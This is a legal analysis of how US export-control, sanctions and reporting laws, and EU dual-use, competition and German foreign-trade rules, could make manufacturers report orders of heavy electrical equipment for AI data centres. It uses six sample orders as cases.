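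The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, notes that the Energy Secretary may consider a product's software, remote access and maintenance arrangements when deciding whether the order covers it. The order excludes items not on its equipment list and those with wider uses unrelated to its security concerns. Breached.company (2026) reports that the Secretary may also publish a list of approved vendors but can still ban individual purchases from them.

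The Energy Department could reasonably argue that it needs to know where foreign transformers are going so that it can find the vulnerable ones later. A report for this purpose would include the site, rating, manufacturer and any remote connection. These details would reveal many large AI sites, provided the department could show that their substations were part of the bulk-power system. The department would find it harder to justify asking which company would use the computers, because that does not affect the transformer's safety.

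### Foreign customers of cloud providers

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that is closer to supplier reporting, because it would have made companies report on their customers. Cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, would have had to tell BIS about any transaction with a foreign person that could result in the training of an AI model capable of assisting malicious cyber activity.

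The proposal relied on the emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. IEEPA would cover the transaction because the customer was foreign, even if the computers were in Virginia and belonged to an American company. A rule for heavy electrical equipment could use the same approach to cover order A when the AI developer is foreign.

Each provider would also have needed a program to verify its foreign customers' identities and keep records about them, and would have had to ensure that its foreign resellers did the same. Construction contractors create a similar problem for equipment makers because they often buy transformers for someone else. An agency could require contractors to record the final customer and tell the manufacturer who it is. The manufacturer would still have to ask all its customers, including American ones, about their ownership to find out which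 sales it had to report.

LawAI found that this use of IEEPA was considerably less controversial than using the Defense Production Act to collect reports from AI developers. One likely reason is that the cloud proposal targeted foreign customers, while the Defense Production Act reports would have come from American companies about their own work.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule. Revoking Executive Order 14110 also removed the instruction to collect these reports on AI training. But the requirement to identify foreign customers came from an earlier order, which Trump signed in January 2021 and did not revoke along with 14110, so BIS could still adopt that part of the proposal. The proposal shows how BIS interprets IEEPA, but no company has had to comply with it and no court has reviewed it.

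### Reporting rules already in force

Sanctions rules under IEEPA routinely impose standing duties to report. Under OFAC's rules in 31 CFR Part 501, anyone who holds blocked property must report it within 10 business days and again every year by September 30. An American company that turns down a transaction that sanctions forbid must also report it within 10 business days. A turbine maker that refuses an order from a sanctioned customer may therefore already have to report the order to Treasury.

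These rules help the government show that IEEPA allows reporting duties with no fixed end date. They are a weaker model for AI-related orders because they concern property or transactions that sanctions already restrict, whereas most equipment orders are lawful. Treasury's outbound investment rule is closer in this respect. Since January 2025, it has required American investors to notify Treasury of some legal investments in Chinese AI, semiconductor and quantum companies. The foreign interest in those investments is obvious, as it would be in order C but not in order A.

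### The Supreme Court's tariff decision

The most important recent ruling on IEEPA is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had used it to tax imports from nearly every country, citing drug trafficking and trade deficits. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" importation. The justices disagreed about how to read that word and about the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

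| Opinion | Does "regulate" include tariffs? | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, principal opinion | No. Regulating does not include taxing, and the government could name no statute in which it does. Five other justices agreed. | Applies, even to emergencies and foreign trade. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part. |
| Gorsuch, concurring | No | A rule requiring a clear statement, which protects Congress's powers. It may have less force where the President has constitutional powers of his own. |
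| Barrett, concurring | No, on the most natural reading | A way of reading words in context, not a special hurdle |
| Kagan, with Sotomayor and Jackson | No. IEEPA's verbs and objects combine into 99 powers, and none of the other 98 raises revenue. | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Jackson, concurring | No. Committee reports show that Congress wanted to let the President freeze or control foreign property. | Unnecessary, because the reports show what Congress intended |
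| Thomas, dissenting | Yes | Gives no reason to rule against the President, since Congress can delegate power over foreign trade |
| Kavanaugh, with Thomas and Alito, dissenting | Yes. Tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, like quotas and embargoes. | Satisfied by the text and history, and does not apply to foreign affairs |

A reporting duty avoids the problem that defeated the tariffs. The majority refused to read a power to tax into a general word, but Congress granted the power to require reports in its own paragraph. "Investigate" is also one of the nine verbs in section 1702(a)(1)(B). Even Gorsuch, who demanded the clearest language, wrote that Congress need not use any particular magic words. Roberts also gave weight to the fact that no earlier President had used IEEPA for tariffs. Treasury, by contrast, has long used it to require reports. A rule limited to foreign-made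 transformers should therefore be consistent with the Court's reasoning.

The government might also argue that a President who can ban imports of Korean transformers can take the smaller step of requiring reports on them. The majority rejected a similar argument for tariffs because it considered them "different in kind" from IEEPA's other powers. The government would not need this argument for order C, because IEEPA already authorizes the reports. The argument would not help with order A, because IEEPA does not let the President ban a purely domestic sale in which no foreigner has an interest.

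The decision does make a broad reading of foreign interest riskier. In a passage that five other justices joined, Roberts wrote that each of the nine verbs authorizes an action for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American-owned factory selling transformers to an American buyer in Ohio is neither a foreign actor nor engaged in foreign commerce. The factory in order B has a foreign owner, but its sale is also domestic. Jackson relied on committee reports that also weigh against a broad reading, because they describe a power over property in which foreigners have an interest.

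The government could reply that Roberts was explaining the verbs, not the word "interest", and that the Court expressly declined to define the full extent of the power over imports. This argument might be enough to uphold a rule covering order B, especially if the government could show that foreign parent companies were part of the threat. It would help little with order A unless the buyer was foreign. Ball and Frazier thought that using IEEPA to make American companies submit AI models for vetting would also stretch the statute, and that courts would probably not allow it. Reporting an equipment order is less burdensome, but that does not satisfy the statute's requirement of a foreign interest.

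## The Export Administration Regulations and records of exports

Order D, a sale of gas turbines from South Carolina to Malaysia, is the only one of the six sample orders that leaves the United States. The usual way to regulate such a sale is through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS issues under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The EAR cover ordinary commercial goods as well as dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Exporters already have to file some information about each shipment and keep much more in their own records. BIS could therefore start from these filings and records for order D, but the same rules would give it very little information about orders A, B and C.

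### Why a domestic sale is not an export

The U.S. Code's *§ 4812. Authority of the President* requires the President to control exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The Export Administration Regulations also treat some releases of technology inside the United States as exports. The sale of a finished transformer from Georgia to Ohio is none of these under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions* and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*.

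| Activity | Definition | The Georgia transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States | It stays in the country |
| Re-export | Sending an item from one foreign country to another | It starts in Georgia |
| In-country transfer | A change of end use or end user "within the same foreign country" | Ohio is not in a foreign country |
| Deemed export | Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States | A finished transformer is neither |

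The sale would still not be an export if the buyer in Ohio were a foreign AI company. Selling an object to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if the object is a spacecraft. This differs greatly from IEEPA, under which a foreign buyer's interest in the equipment can be enough for the law to apply.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, all items in the United States, including every transformer in Georgia, are "subject to the EAR". This phrase can mislead because, under the same rules, the status does not by itself create a licence requirement or any other duty. It means that BIS could regulate the transformer if someone exported it.

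Goods of US origin remain subject to the EAR after they leave the United States. The Malaysian buyer in order D would be making a re-export if it sent its turbines to Indonesia, or an in-country transfer if it sold them to another company in Malaysia. Foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR mainly when they contain enough controlled US parts, usually more than 25% by value, or when they are products of certain US technology. The German turbines in order F are probably not subject to the EAR.

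### How BIS would classify the equipment

BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which describes items that need a licence for at least some destinations. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is called EAR99. Makers normally classify their own products but can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure.

Most heavy electrical equipment is probably EAR99, because the list concentrates on goods with nuclear, military or other sensitive uses. The exact answer depends on the model:

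- Large power transformers for the grid are probably EAR99, although a maker would have to check separately any control software that it exports with them.
- Heavy-duty gas turbines for power stations are probably EAR99 too. Aeroderivative turbines need a closer look because they share designs with aircraft engines. The list also controls some technology for making turbine parts, even where the finished machine is unlisted.
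- Ordinary switchgear is probably EAR99. The list does cover some very fast high-power switches, because they can trigger nuclear weapons.
- Chillers are probably EAR99, but the list covers some heat exchangers made of corrosion-resistant materials, which a chemical weapons plant could use.

An EAR99 item usually needs no licence, so BIS receives no application describing the buyer and the intended use. Exceptions apply to embargoed countries, restricted buyers and prohibited uses. In 2023, for example, BIS extended its controls on Russia and Belarus to all goods in the tariff chapters for machinery and electrical equipment, which include all four types of heavy electrical equipment.

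The restrictions on buyers can cover even ordinary equipment. LexBlog describes a case in which BIS alleged that the Chinese arm of Exyte, a construction company, had supplied 884 items worth about $2.85 million to a plant of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, including flowmeters and voltage sag protectors, which shield machinery from brief drops in voltage. Local suppliers in China handled the items, but SMIC was on BIS's Entity List of restricted buyers, so each transfer of an item covered by the EAR needed a licence. A transformer for a data centre owned by a listed company would need a licence for the same reason. Order D would not need one unless the Malaysian buyer or its intended use fell under one of these restrictions.

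### What an exporter already has to keep and file

Part 762 of the EAR requires exporters to keep records of their transactions for five years, whether or not they needed a licence. These records include contracts, correspondence, invitations to bid and financial records. Exporters must also keep records of negotiations connected with an export, but not of a mere inquiry that the seller turns down. The five years generally run from the export or a later known re-export. A turbine maker that signs a contract in 2026 and ships in 2031 would therefore have to keep the contract until at least 2036.

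The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inspect and copy the records at no cost to the government. According to BIS, its enforcement offices first ask for voluntary cooperation, and if that fails, they can issue a subpoena and have the Commerce Department ask a district court to enforce it. Part 762 does not require exporters to send BIS anything unless it asks, so BIS has to know which exporter to ask.

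Exporters must also file electronic export information through the government's Automated Export System before most shipments containing more than $2,500 of any one type of commodity. This requirement comes from the Foreign Trade Regulations, introduced in the eCFR's *§ 30.1 Purpose and definitions*. The filing identifies the exporter, the ultimate consignee (the party that receives the goods abroad) and the destination country, and lists the type, quantity and value of the goods. The Census Bureau uses the information only for statistics, but BIS and customs officials can use it to enforce export controls.

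This filing is the nearest thing to an existing report on order D, but the exporter submits it shortly before the turbines leave, which may be five years after the order. The consignee may be a construction contractor or a power company, and its address may be an office in Kuala Lumpur rather than the site. The filing doesn't show whether the site will train AI models. BIS could use the customs code to identify large gas turbines and then ask the exporter for the contract, but by then the data centre building might already be finished.

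### Special reports

BIS could write a new reporting rule to learn about orders earlier. According to the U.S. Code, section 4813(a)(8) of the Act lets the Commerce Secretary demand any information that is "necessary" for implementing the Act, from foreigners as well as from a "United States person", and another paragraph of that section lets the Secretary monitor shipments. Part 743 of the EAR already has several standing reporting requirements. Counsel Stack's *Special Reporting and Notification* lists reports on high-performance computers, thermal cameras, conventional arms and certain quantum technology, among others, but none on electrical equipment.

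The reporting rule for thermal cameras is the best model for a rule on turbines. Anyone who exports more than 100 cameras of a specified type to certain friendly countries without an individual licence must report it to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the agency. BIS thus already collects reports on exports for which it does not require a specific licence. Another model is the rule that some chip factories must report on advanced chips they produce for authorized designers, since it makes a supplier report on work for its customers. Reports on items listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, are due twice a year, according to BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*, which shows that a reporting duty can recur indefinitely.

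A similar rule for turbines might apply to any exporter that agrees to supply at least 50 megawatts of generating capacity to one foreign site. On signing the contract, the exporter would report the buyer, site, rating, delivery date and intended use to BIS. Existing reports cover past exports, so BIS would have to explain why it needed to know about planned ones. It could say that it needs time to investigate the buyer before the turbines leave, which is also why exporters apply for licences in advance.

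BIS would also have to show that the information was "necessary" to carry out export controls. It could plausibly argue that the information would help detect diversion of AI chips. For example, a Malaysian site that orders 500 megawatts of turbines could power about 330,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, at the earlier figure of 1.5 kilowatts per chip. If export records showed only 100,000 chips going to the site, BIS might ask what the rest of the power was for. There could be an innocent explanation, since sites buy spare turbines and install chips gradually, but the discrepancy would help BIS decide which sites to visit. The same comparison would not help enforce export controls at a site in Ohio, where using American chips involves no export.

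Section 4813(a)(8) can support a reporting requirement on its own, and the penalties section of the 2018 Act makes it unlawful to disobey "any reporting or recordkeeping requirements". A supplier could object that Congress narrowed the relevant wording, but these provisions make that objection weak. The Export Administration Act of 1979, reproduced in the U.S. Code (2017), expressly let officials "require such reports or the keeping of such records" as enforcement called for, and the enforcement section of the 2018 Act does not repeat that phrase. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, which could be hundreds of millions of dollars for a large turbine order.

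### Licences and "is informed" letters

BIS can get more detail from an exporter that needs a licence. The application identifies the purchaser, consignee, end user and intended use, and section 4813(a)(5) allows BIS to attach conditions to its approval. For turbines, BIS might require the exporter to confirm the installation site and report any later change of user. BIS could not currently do this for order D, because an EAR99 turbine going to an ordinary buyer in Malaysia probably needs no licence.

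BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it needs a licence for exports it could otherwise make freely. The Act authorizes BIS to inform exporters "individually by specific notice", and the letters take effect without a new regulation. LawAI cites a letter that BIS sent to Nvidia on August 26, 2022, which immediately required licences for certain chips going to China and Russia because BIS saw a risk of military use.

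These letters normally depend on one of the EAR's catch-all controls, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. The Federal Register's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) describes notice provisions in the sections on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological uses. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS has used the letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, often before imposing public restrictions. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that BIS has also identified the letters as a way to warn companies about diversion risks.

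Section 744.22, on military intelligence, is probably the most useful catch-all for turbines. It covers any item subject to the EAR, including EAR99 goods. BIS could tell the turbine maker to apply for a licence if it had evidence that the Malaysian site would train models for Chinese military intelligence, but evidence of the site's size alone would not be enough.

A letter is a clumsy way to collect information because it stops the sale until BIS approves it. The Act's policy is to use export controls only after considering their effect on the American economy. Congress also told the Commerce Department to examine whether comparable foreign goods would make a control ineffective. A licence requirement for every data-centre turbine could send customers to Siemens Energy or Mitsubishi, although those suppliers' backlogs would limit how many could switch. A Part 743 report would give BIS much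 of the same information without delaying the sale.

### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department, BIS's parent, extended these powers much further in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to the AI company Anthropic on June 12. The letter required a licence before Anthropic exported, re-exported or transferred its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government was reportedly worried about a way to bypass the models' safeguards that could help users find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

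The department relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows notices about diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. A Harvard Law Review essay points out that the second provision did not match the order, which covered all foreign nationals and did not explain how military intelligence would use the models.

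According to Mayer Brown, it was also new for the department to treat an AI model itself as a controlled item and remote access to the model as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let BIS regulate remote access, which suggests that some members thought BIS lacked the power.

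Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority. The episode shows what BIS and its parent department were willing to try, but it is poor evidence of whether a court would uphold such measures.

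It may also have made other companies more willing to cooperate. Under an executive order of June 2, the government set up a voluntary framework for companies to work with it before releasing advanced models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), the government has not published the framework, so it is unclear even which models it covers. Turbine makers might similarly volunteer information about their foreign orders if they feared that a letter would hold up their exports. They would have less to fear than Anthropic did, because gas turbines are not really an emerging technology and the department would have to rely on a catch-all provision.

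BIS would not need the letter's most doubtful argument for a physical shipment to Malaysia, since the turbines plainly leave the country. The letter is little help with domestic sales. It affected people inside the United States because the department treated giving them access to the models as an export. Selling a finished transformer releases no comparable technology, even if a foreign engineer installs it.

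### Can BIS ask about domestic customers?

Smugglers often buy controlled goods inside the United States and then ship them abroad, so BIS sometimes has good reason to investigate a domestic sale. The Act gives BIS two ways to get the seller's records, both set out in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*. BIS can require books, records and other information from "any person subject to" the Act, or it can subpoena "any person". A supplier that never exports could argue that it is not subject to the Act, and BIS could answer that all goods in the United States are subject to the EAR. BIS can avoid this dispute by issuing a subpoena.

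Either way, BIS must be acting to enforce the Act. If it suspects that a trading company in Ohio is sending mobile gas turbines to Russia, it can subpoena the factory's records of sales to that company. A court would probably enforce the subpoena even though the first sale was domestic. BIS could also subpoena the trading company and the contractor that moved the turbines.

It is much harder to justify a rule requiring every transformer maker to report every domestic customer to detect smuggling. Section 4813(a)(8) is not limited to exporters, so BIS would have a textual argument. But the information must be necessary, and the facts suggest it is not. A large power transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and its maker usually builds it for a particular grid connection. A utility that has waited three years for one is unlikely to export it secretly. Exporting an EAR99 transformer to most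 countries also requires no licence, so there would often be no violation to detect.

BIS might have a better case for a narrow rule on resellers that order equipment without naming an installation site, especially if the equipment is easy to move. That rule would help enforce export controls but would miss nearly all large AI sites, whose buyers give a delivery address.

The government might try two broader arguments. The first is that the Act's purposes include strengthening the US defense industrial base. But the Act's policy statement says that exports and certain other activities should "be controlled" for that purpose, which does not create a general power to study domestic industry. BIS's section 705 surveys are better suited to that. The second argument relies on the department's position in June. If remote access is an export, an Ohio data centre that serves foreign customers is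 involved in exports every day, and BIS might want to know its size. Even if a court accepted this, the natural party to question would be the data centre's operator, not the company that sold it a transformer.

### Freedom from the Administrative Procedure Act

BIS has an unusual procedural advantage under export law. Section 4821(a) exempts functions under the 2018 Act from several parts of the Administrative Procedure Act:

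- section 551, which contains definitions;
- section 553, which requires agencies to publish most proposed rules and take comments;
- sections 554 to 559, which include the requirements for formal hearings;
- sections 701 to 706, which allow courts to review agency action and set it aside if it is arbitrary or capricious.

BIS could therefore add a turbine report to Part 743 without first taking comments. Exporters also could not challenge the requirement as arbitrary, the argument that stopped EIA's cryptocurrency survey. They could still claim that BIS had gone beyond the 2018 Act or violated the Constitution. The exemption does not cover hearings on civil penalties, for which the Act has its own rule.

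The President must still notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR and explain the reasons for the change. BIS would also still need OMB clearance, because the exemption does not cover the Paperwork Reduction Act. Under the 2018 Act, reporting requirements should be designed to keep costs down as far as effective enforcement allows.

These advantages give the government a reason to describe a domestic reporting rule as an export control, but the exemption covers only functions exercised under the 2018 Act. If a court decided that reports on Ohio data centres were not necessary to carry out that Act, the exemption would not give the government authority to require them.

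### Orders D, A, B and C

For order D, BIS could already get the contract by asking the manufacturer for it, but it would have trouble learning that the contract exists before the export filing. A Part 743 rule requiring a report at signing would solve this. The report should name the final user and the site as well as the buyer. If a report raised suspicions about military intelligence, BIS could then send an "is informed" letter.

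The manufacturer could avoid a rule limited to US exports by filling the order from a factory abroad, such as GE Vernova's French plant. A French-made turbine would be subject to the EAR only if it had enough controlled US content or met another test for foreign-made goods. BIS might still try to require a report from the American parent as a "United States person", but it would have to explain why it needed to know about an item it does not control.

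BIS could share reports on order D fairly widely within the government. Section 4820(h) requires BIS to withhold the reports from the public unless the Secretary decides that release is in the national interest. BIS can exchange licensing and enforcement information with other enforcement agencies, and can share it with the rest of the government case by case. The chair or senior minority member of a relevant congressional committee can also demand the reports. An office tracking AI construction abroad could therefore probably see BIS's data, though it could not see individual census returns.

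Order A involves no export, so the manufacturer has no export filing to make and no duty under Part 762 to keep the sales contract. BIS could subpoena the contract if it suspected that the buyer was planning an illegal export. Without such a suspicion, export law is poorly suited to obtaining information about this order.

Order B is almost the same. The foreign-owned factory may send design drawings to its parent company's engineers abroad, or show them to foreign engineers in the United States, and both can count as exports of technology. The factory may have to keep records of these transfers even if no licence is needed. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so a transformer drawing may qualify but a purchase order that names an AI company does not. BIS would therefore get a record of the design, which would identify the site only by chance.

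Order C is an import, since it brings Korean transformers into Texas. The transformers become subject to the EAR on arrival, but only in the sense that BIS could regulate their later export. If the Texas buyer sold them to a site in Mexico, it would have to make an export filing and keep the records like any other exporter. While they stay in Texas, BIS has no more power over the order under export law than it has over order A.

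## The EU dual-use regulation and European laws that reach internal sales

American law hardly touches orders E and F, the sales of Italian chillers to a site in Spain and of German gas turbines to a site in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The EU's counterpart to the EAR is the dual-use regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021, Official Journal of the European Union). It applies directly in every member state, but national authorities issue the licences and enforce the rules. Germany's main authority is the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA). The regulation mostly covers goods that leave the EU customs territory, so it is of some use for order F and very little for order E.

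### Listed items and the catch-all

Article 3 requires a licence to export anything listed in Annex I. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, an official summary, explains that applicants must give complete information on the end user, the destination and the end use. If large gas turbines were on the list, BAFA would learn who the end user was before the turbines left Germany.

Heavy electrical equipment is probably not on Annex I, the EU dual-use regulation's control list. The annex has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace and propulsion, and none is for power equipment. It follows the same international agreements as much of the American list, so the items that come closest to covering heavy electrical equipment are similar on both lists.

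| Equipment | Nearest entries in Annex I | Ordinary data-centre order |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | Certain direct-current power supplies with nuclear uses | Probably unlisted |
| Gas turbines | Aircraft engines and some large ship turbines, including industrial models adapted for ships | Probably unlisted, but some technology for making turbine parts needs a licence |
| Switchgear | Very fast switches that can trigger nuclear weapons | Probably unlisted |
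| Chillers | Corrosion-resistant heat exchangers for chemical plants | Probably unlisted |

Article 4 is a catch-all control on unlisted items that covers three uses: weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for military goods that were exported illegally. An exporter that knows its goods are for one of these uses must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. The authority can also tell an exporter that it needs a licence, much as BIS does with an "is informed" letter.

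Article 5 imposes a similar duty to notify for unlisted surveillance technology, but it does not cover turbines. Order F would rarely trigger the duty under Article 4 either, because training a commercial AI model is not one of the three uses. Even a site that trained models for the Emirati armed forces would usually fall outside those uses, because the EU has no arms embargo on the UAE.

Member states may lower the threshold from knowledge to suspicion. By May 2026, 15 had done so in full and Belgium in part, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's notice on *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Italy is one of the 15, so an Italian turbine maker with grounds for suspecting one of the three uses would need a licence. Germany has not lowered the threshold, so a German maker with the same suspicion could ship until it knew of such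 a use or heard from BAFA.

### National lists

Article 9 lets member states ban or require licences for exports of unlisted dual-use items for reasons of public security or human rights. Nineteen of the 27 member states, including Germany, told the Commission that they use this power.

Germany's additions show how little the current lists have to do with data-centre equipment. They include quantum computers, chipmaking tools and monitoring centres for intercepting telecommunications. One entry covers cooling systems, but only those that work within a few degrees of absolute zero, whereas a data-centre chiller cools water to roughly room temperature.

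Germany could add large gas turbines for data centres to its list, and BAFA would then receive a licence application for each one. The Court of Justice has held since the 1990s that public security includes a state's external security, but the government would still need to explain why a power plant for an Emirati data centre threatens that security. It would also have to show that the turbine is a dual-use item. A turbine can power an army base, but so can most generators, and an exporter could fairly object that this reading would cover almost any industrial product.

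A German listing could also affect exports from other member states. Under Article 10, another member state can require a licence for an item on Germany's published list if that state has told its own exporter that the item may be for a use that threatens public security or human rights. This would help if an Emirati buyer moved its order to a factory in Italy, but not if the buyer went to GE Vernova or Mitsubishi instead.

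### What order F leaves on record

Article 27 requires exporters of dual-use items to keep detailed records for five years. The records must identify the goods, their quantity, the exporter and the consignee, as well as the end use and end user if the exporter knows them. An exporter selling to a construction contractor may not know who will use the equipment or for what.

Article 28 looks more promising because it requires member states to let their authorities gather information on orders and transactions involving dual-use items, and it is not limited to listed goods or completed exports. But the article is addressed to governments, so a supplier's duty to answer has to come from national law. Authorities may also gather the information only to check that exporters are applying the regulation properly.

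The German seller cannot easily avoid these duties by handing over the turbines at the factory gate. Under the definition that EU Monitor reproduces, if the contract gives a buyer outside the EU the right to dispose of the goods, the exporter is the contracting party inside the EU, here the German seller. The seller or its agent will also file a customs export declaration, though perhaps years after the order.

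Even a complete file may list the wrong location for the equipment. In 2017, four turbines that Siemens had sold for a power station at Taman, in southern Russia, were found in Crimea, where EU sanctions barred such deliveries. Siemens said its customer had moved them in breach of contract. A rule on order F should therefore require a second report at installation, when the manufacturer's engineers are often on site.

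### Order E and transfers within the EU

Article 11 requires a licence to send goods from one member state to another only if they appear in Annex IV, a short list of the most sensitive items, such as stealth technology. A member state may also require a licence for other goods if they are bound for a destination outside the EU to which their export would need one. Chillers that an Italian maker sends to Spain, and that stay there, meet neither condition. An Italian official could question the maker to check that the chillers were staying in Spain, but would need some reason to doubt it.

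Two other European rules already require the chiller maker to report some details of order E. For value added tax, a business that sells goods to a business in another member state normally files a periodic statement giving each customer's tax number and the value of the sales. Larger exporters also file monthly statistics on trade within the EU, known as Intrastat, which show the type of goods, the destination country and, since 2022, the customer's tax number.

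The Italian authorities may therefore already have a record that a Spanish company bought several million euros' worth of refrigerating equipment. The record omits the delivery address and cooling capacity, and the maker files it only after the sale. If the buyer was a contractor, the tax number identifies only the contractor. EU statistical law also generally restricts Intrastat returns to statistical use, so a security agency would have to rely on the tax records, which it may have no right to access.

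### Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act

German law shows how a member state can supply the rules that the regulation leaves to it. Section 23 of the *Foreign Trade and Payments Act* (2013), in the translation posted by Respectus, lets BAFA, the customs offices and the Bundesbank (Germany's central bank) demand information and business documents. Customs and the Bundesbank can also inspect premises, with BAFA's staff taking part, and search a firm's computer records. Anyone who participates "directly or indirectly" in foreign trade must answer, including contractors that handle part of an exporter's work.

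Under section 23, the authority may ask only for what it needs to monitor compliance with German and EU foreign trade law. For order F, BAFA could therefore ask for the contract to check whether the buyer has links to a weapons program, and the manufacturer would have to comply unless its answers might incriminate it. It would be harder to use section 23 to demand a list of every turbine sale each quarter, because that would create a new duty rather than check an existing one. The Bundesbank's practice fits this reading. Its *Information on the reporting system* explains that it uses section 23 to audit firms that already have to report foreign payments and assets.

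The maximum fine for defying a section 23 order is €30,000, according to Bundesbank's *Außenwirtschaftsgesetz (AWG)* (2013), an extract from the Act. That is a trivial sum for a turbine maker, and BAFA has more influence through the licences and certificates that exporters want from it. The Act makes both depend on the applicant's reliability. A firm that is unsure about an Emirati customer may ask BAFA to certify that the sale needs no licence, and in doing so it voluntarily gives BAFA details of the order, possibly well before delivery.

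#### A standing duty by ordinance

Section 11(2) is a better basis for regular reports. It lets the federal government issue an ordinance (secondary legislation) requiring firms to report foreign trade transactions. One permitted purpose is to find out whether the conditions for imposing a restriction exist. Germany could say that it needs to know how many large turbines are going to AI sites abroad before it decides whether to list them under Article 9. This reason is more convincing than most available to an American agency, because the Act treats gathering information as a step towards deciding on a control.

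The ordinance would not need the approval of the Bundesrat, the upper chamber. The Bundestag, the lower chamber, would have four months to force the government to revoke it.

Under this Act, a sale to a customer in another EU country is foreign trade. The Act defines a foreigner as anyone who is not resident in Germany, and it has a separate term, "transfer", for deliveries between Germany and the rest of the EU. If the chillers in order E came from a German factory, the German government could in principle require a report on them, even though the dual-use regulation treats the sale as internal to the EU. However, a reporting requirement that applied only to sales to other member states could breach the EU's rules on the free movement of goods unless Germany had a good justification.

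A sale from a German factory to a data centre in Frankfurt is normally outside the Act. This is usually true even if the customer is an American AI company, because its German subsidiary counts as a resident, and so does a branch that has its management and separate accounts in Germany.

The Act applies parts of the Federal Statistics Act, including its secrecy rule, to reports under section 11(2), so BAFA could probably not pass a supplier's reports to an intelligence service without another legal basis. The government might avoid this restriction by issuing an ordinance under section 4, which allows it to impose "obligations to act" to protect Germany's essential security interests. Breaking such an ordinance can lead to a fine of up to €500,000. But section 4 obligations must interfere with business as little as possible, and the government must revoke them once the reason for them no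 longer applies.

### Requests under EU competition law

Regulation 1/2003, the EU's main procedural law on antitrust, covers sales within a member state as well as sales between member states. Article 18 lets the European Commission require companies to provide "all necessary information" for its competition work. The Commission can send a simple request, which a company may decline, or adopt a formal decision, which a company must obey. A company that ignores a decision or answers it wrongly risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover, and the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until it complies. For a manufacturer with sales of €30 billion, the fine alone could reach €300 million, far more than any other law in this section allows.

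The Commission can use Article 18 when it investigates a suspected violation or conducts a sector inquiry under Article 17. It may open a sector inquiry when price rigidity, trade patterns or other circumstances suggest that competition is not working properly, even if it does not suspect any particular company. In its inquiry into online commerce, which ended in 2017, the Commission collected information from nearly 1,900 companies and about 8,000 contracts. It could collect contracts for transformers, turbines and chillers in the same way, including the one for order E.

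In 2007 the European Commission fined a group of switchgear makers about €750 million for dividing up projects and fixing prices, and in 2009 it fined makers of power transformers about €68 million for a market-sharing agreement between European and Japanese producers. Investigators in cases like these need to know who won which order. Because a few manufacturers hold backlogs of several years, the Commission could easily justify an inquiry into how they allocate production slots. Like the FTC, it could also examine whether AI companies' reservations shut out smaller buyers.

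Such an inquiry could also cover Order F, because a turbine promised to the UAE is unavailable to European utilities. For this purpose, the Commission would want the order's size and date, but would have less reason to ask where in the UAE the turbines were going.

Competition law has two weaknesses as a way of tracking AI sites. First, an inquiry ends, and Article 17 does not provide for annual reports like those the FTC can require. Second, Article 28 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission use the information only for the purpose for which it collected it. The Commission can publish findings on the market as a whole, but it could not give a map of delivery sites to officials working on AI policy.

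### The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act

Since May 29, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2747 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) has also empowered the Commission to question manufacturers during a crisis. The EU adopted it because governments knew too little about supplies of goods such as protective equipment early in the COVID-19 pandemic. The regulation excludes semiconductors, so it does not cover AI chips. It also excludes electricity and fuels, but not the machines that produce or carry electricity.

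The Commission has to go through four steps before a transformer maker must respond.

1. The Council, which represents the member states, activates the emergency mode on a proposal from the Commission. It does this for up to six months at a time and must list transformers as "crisis-relevant goods".
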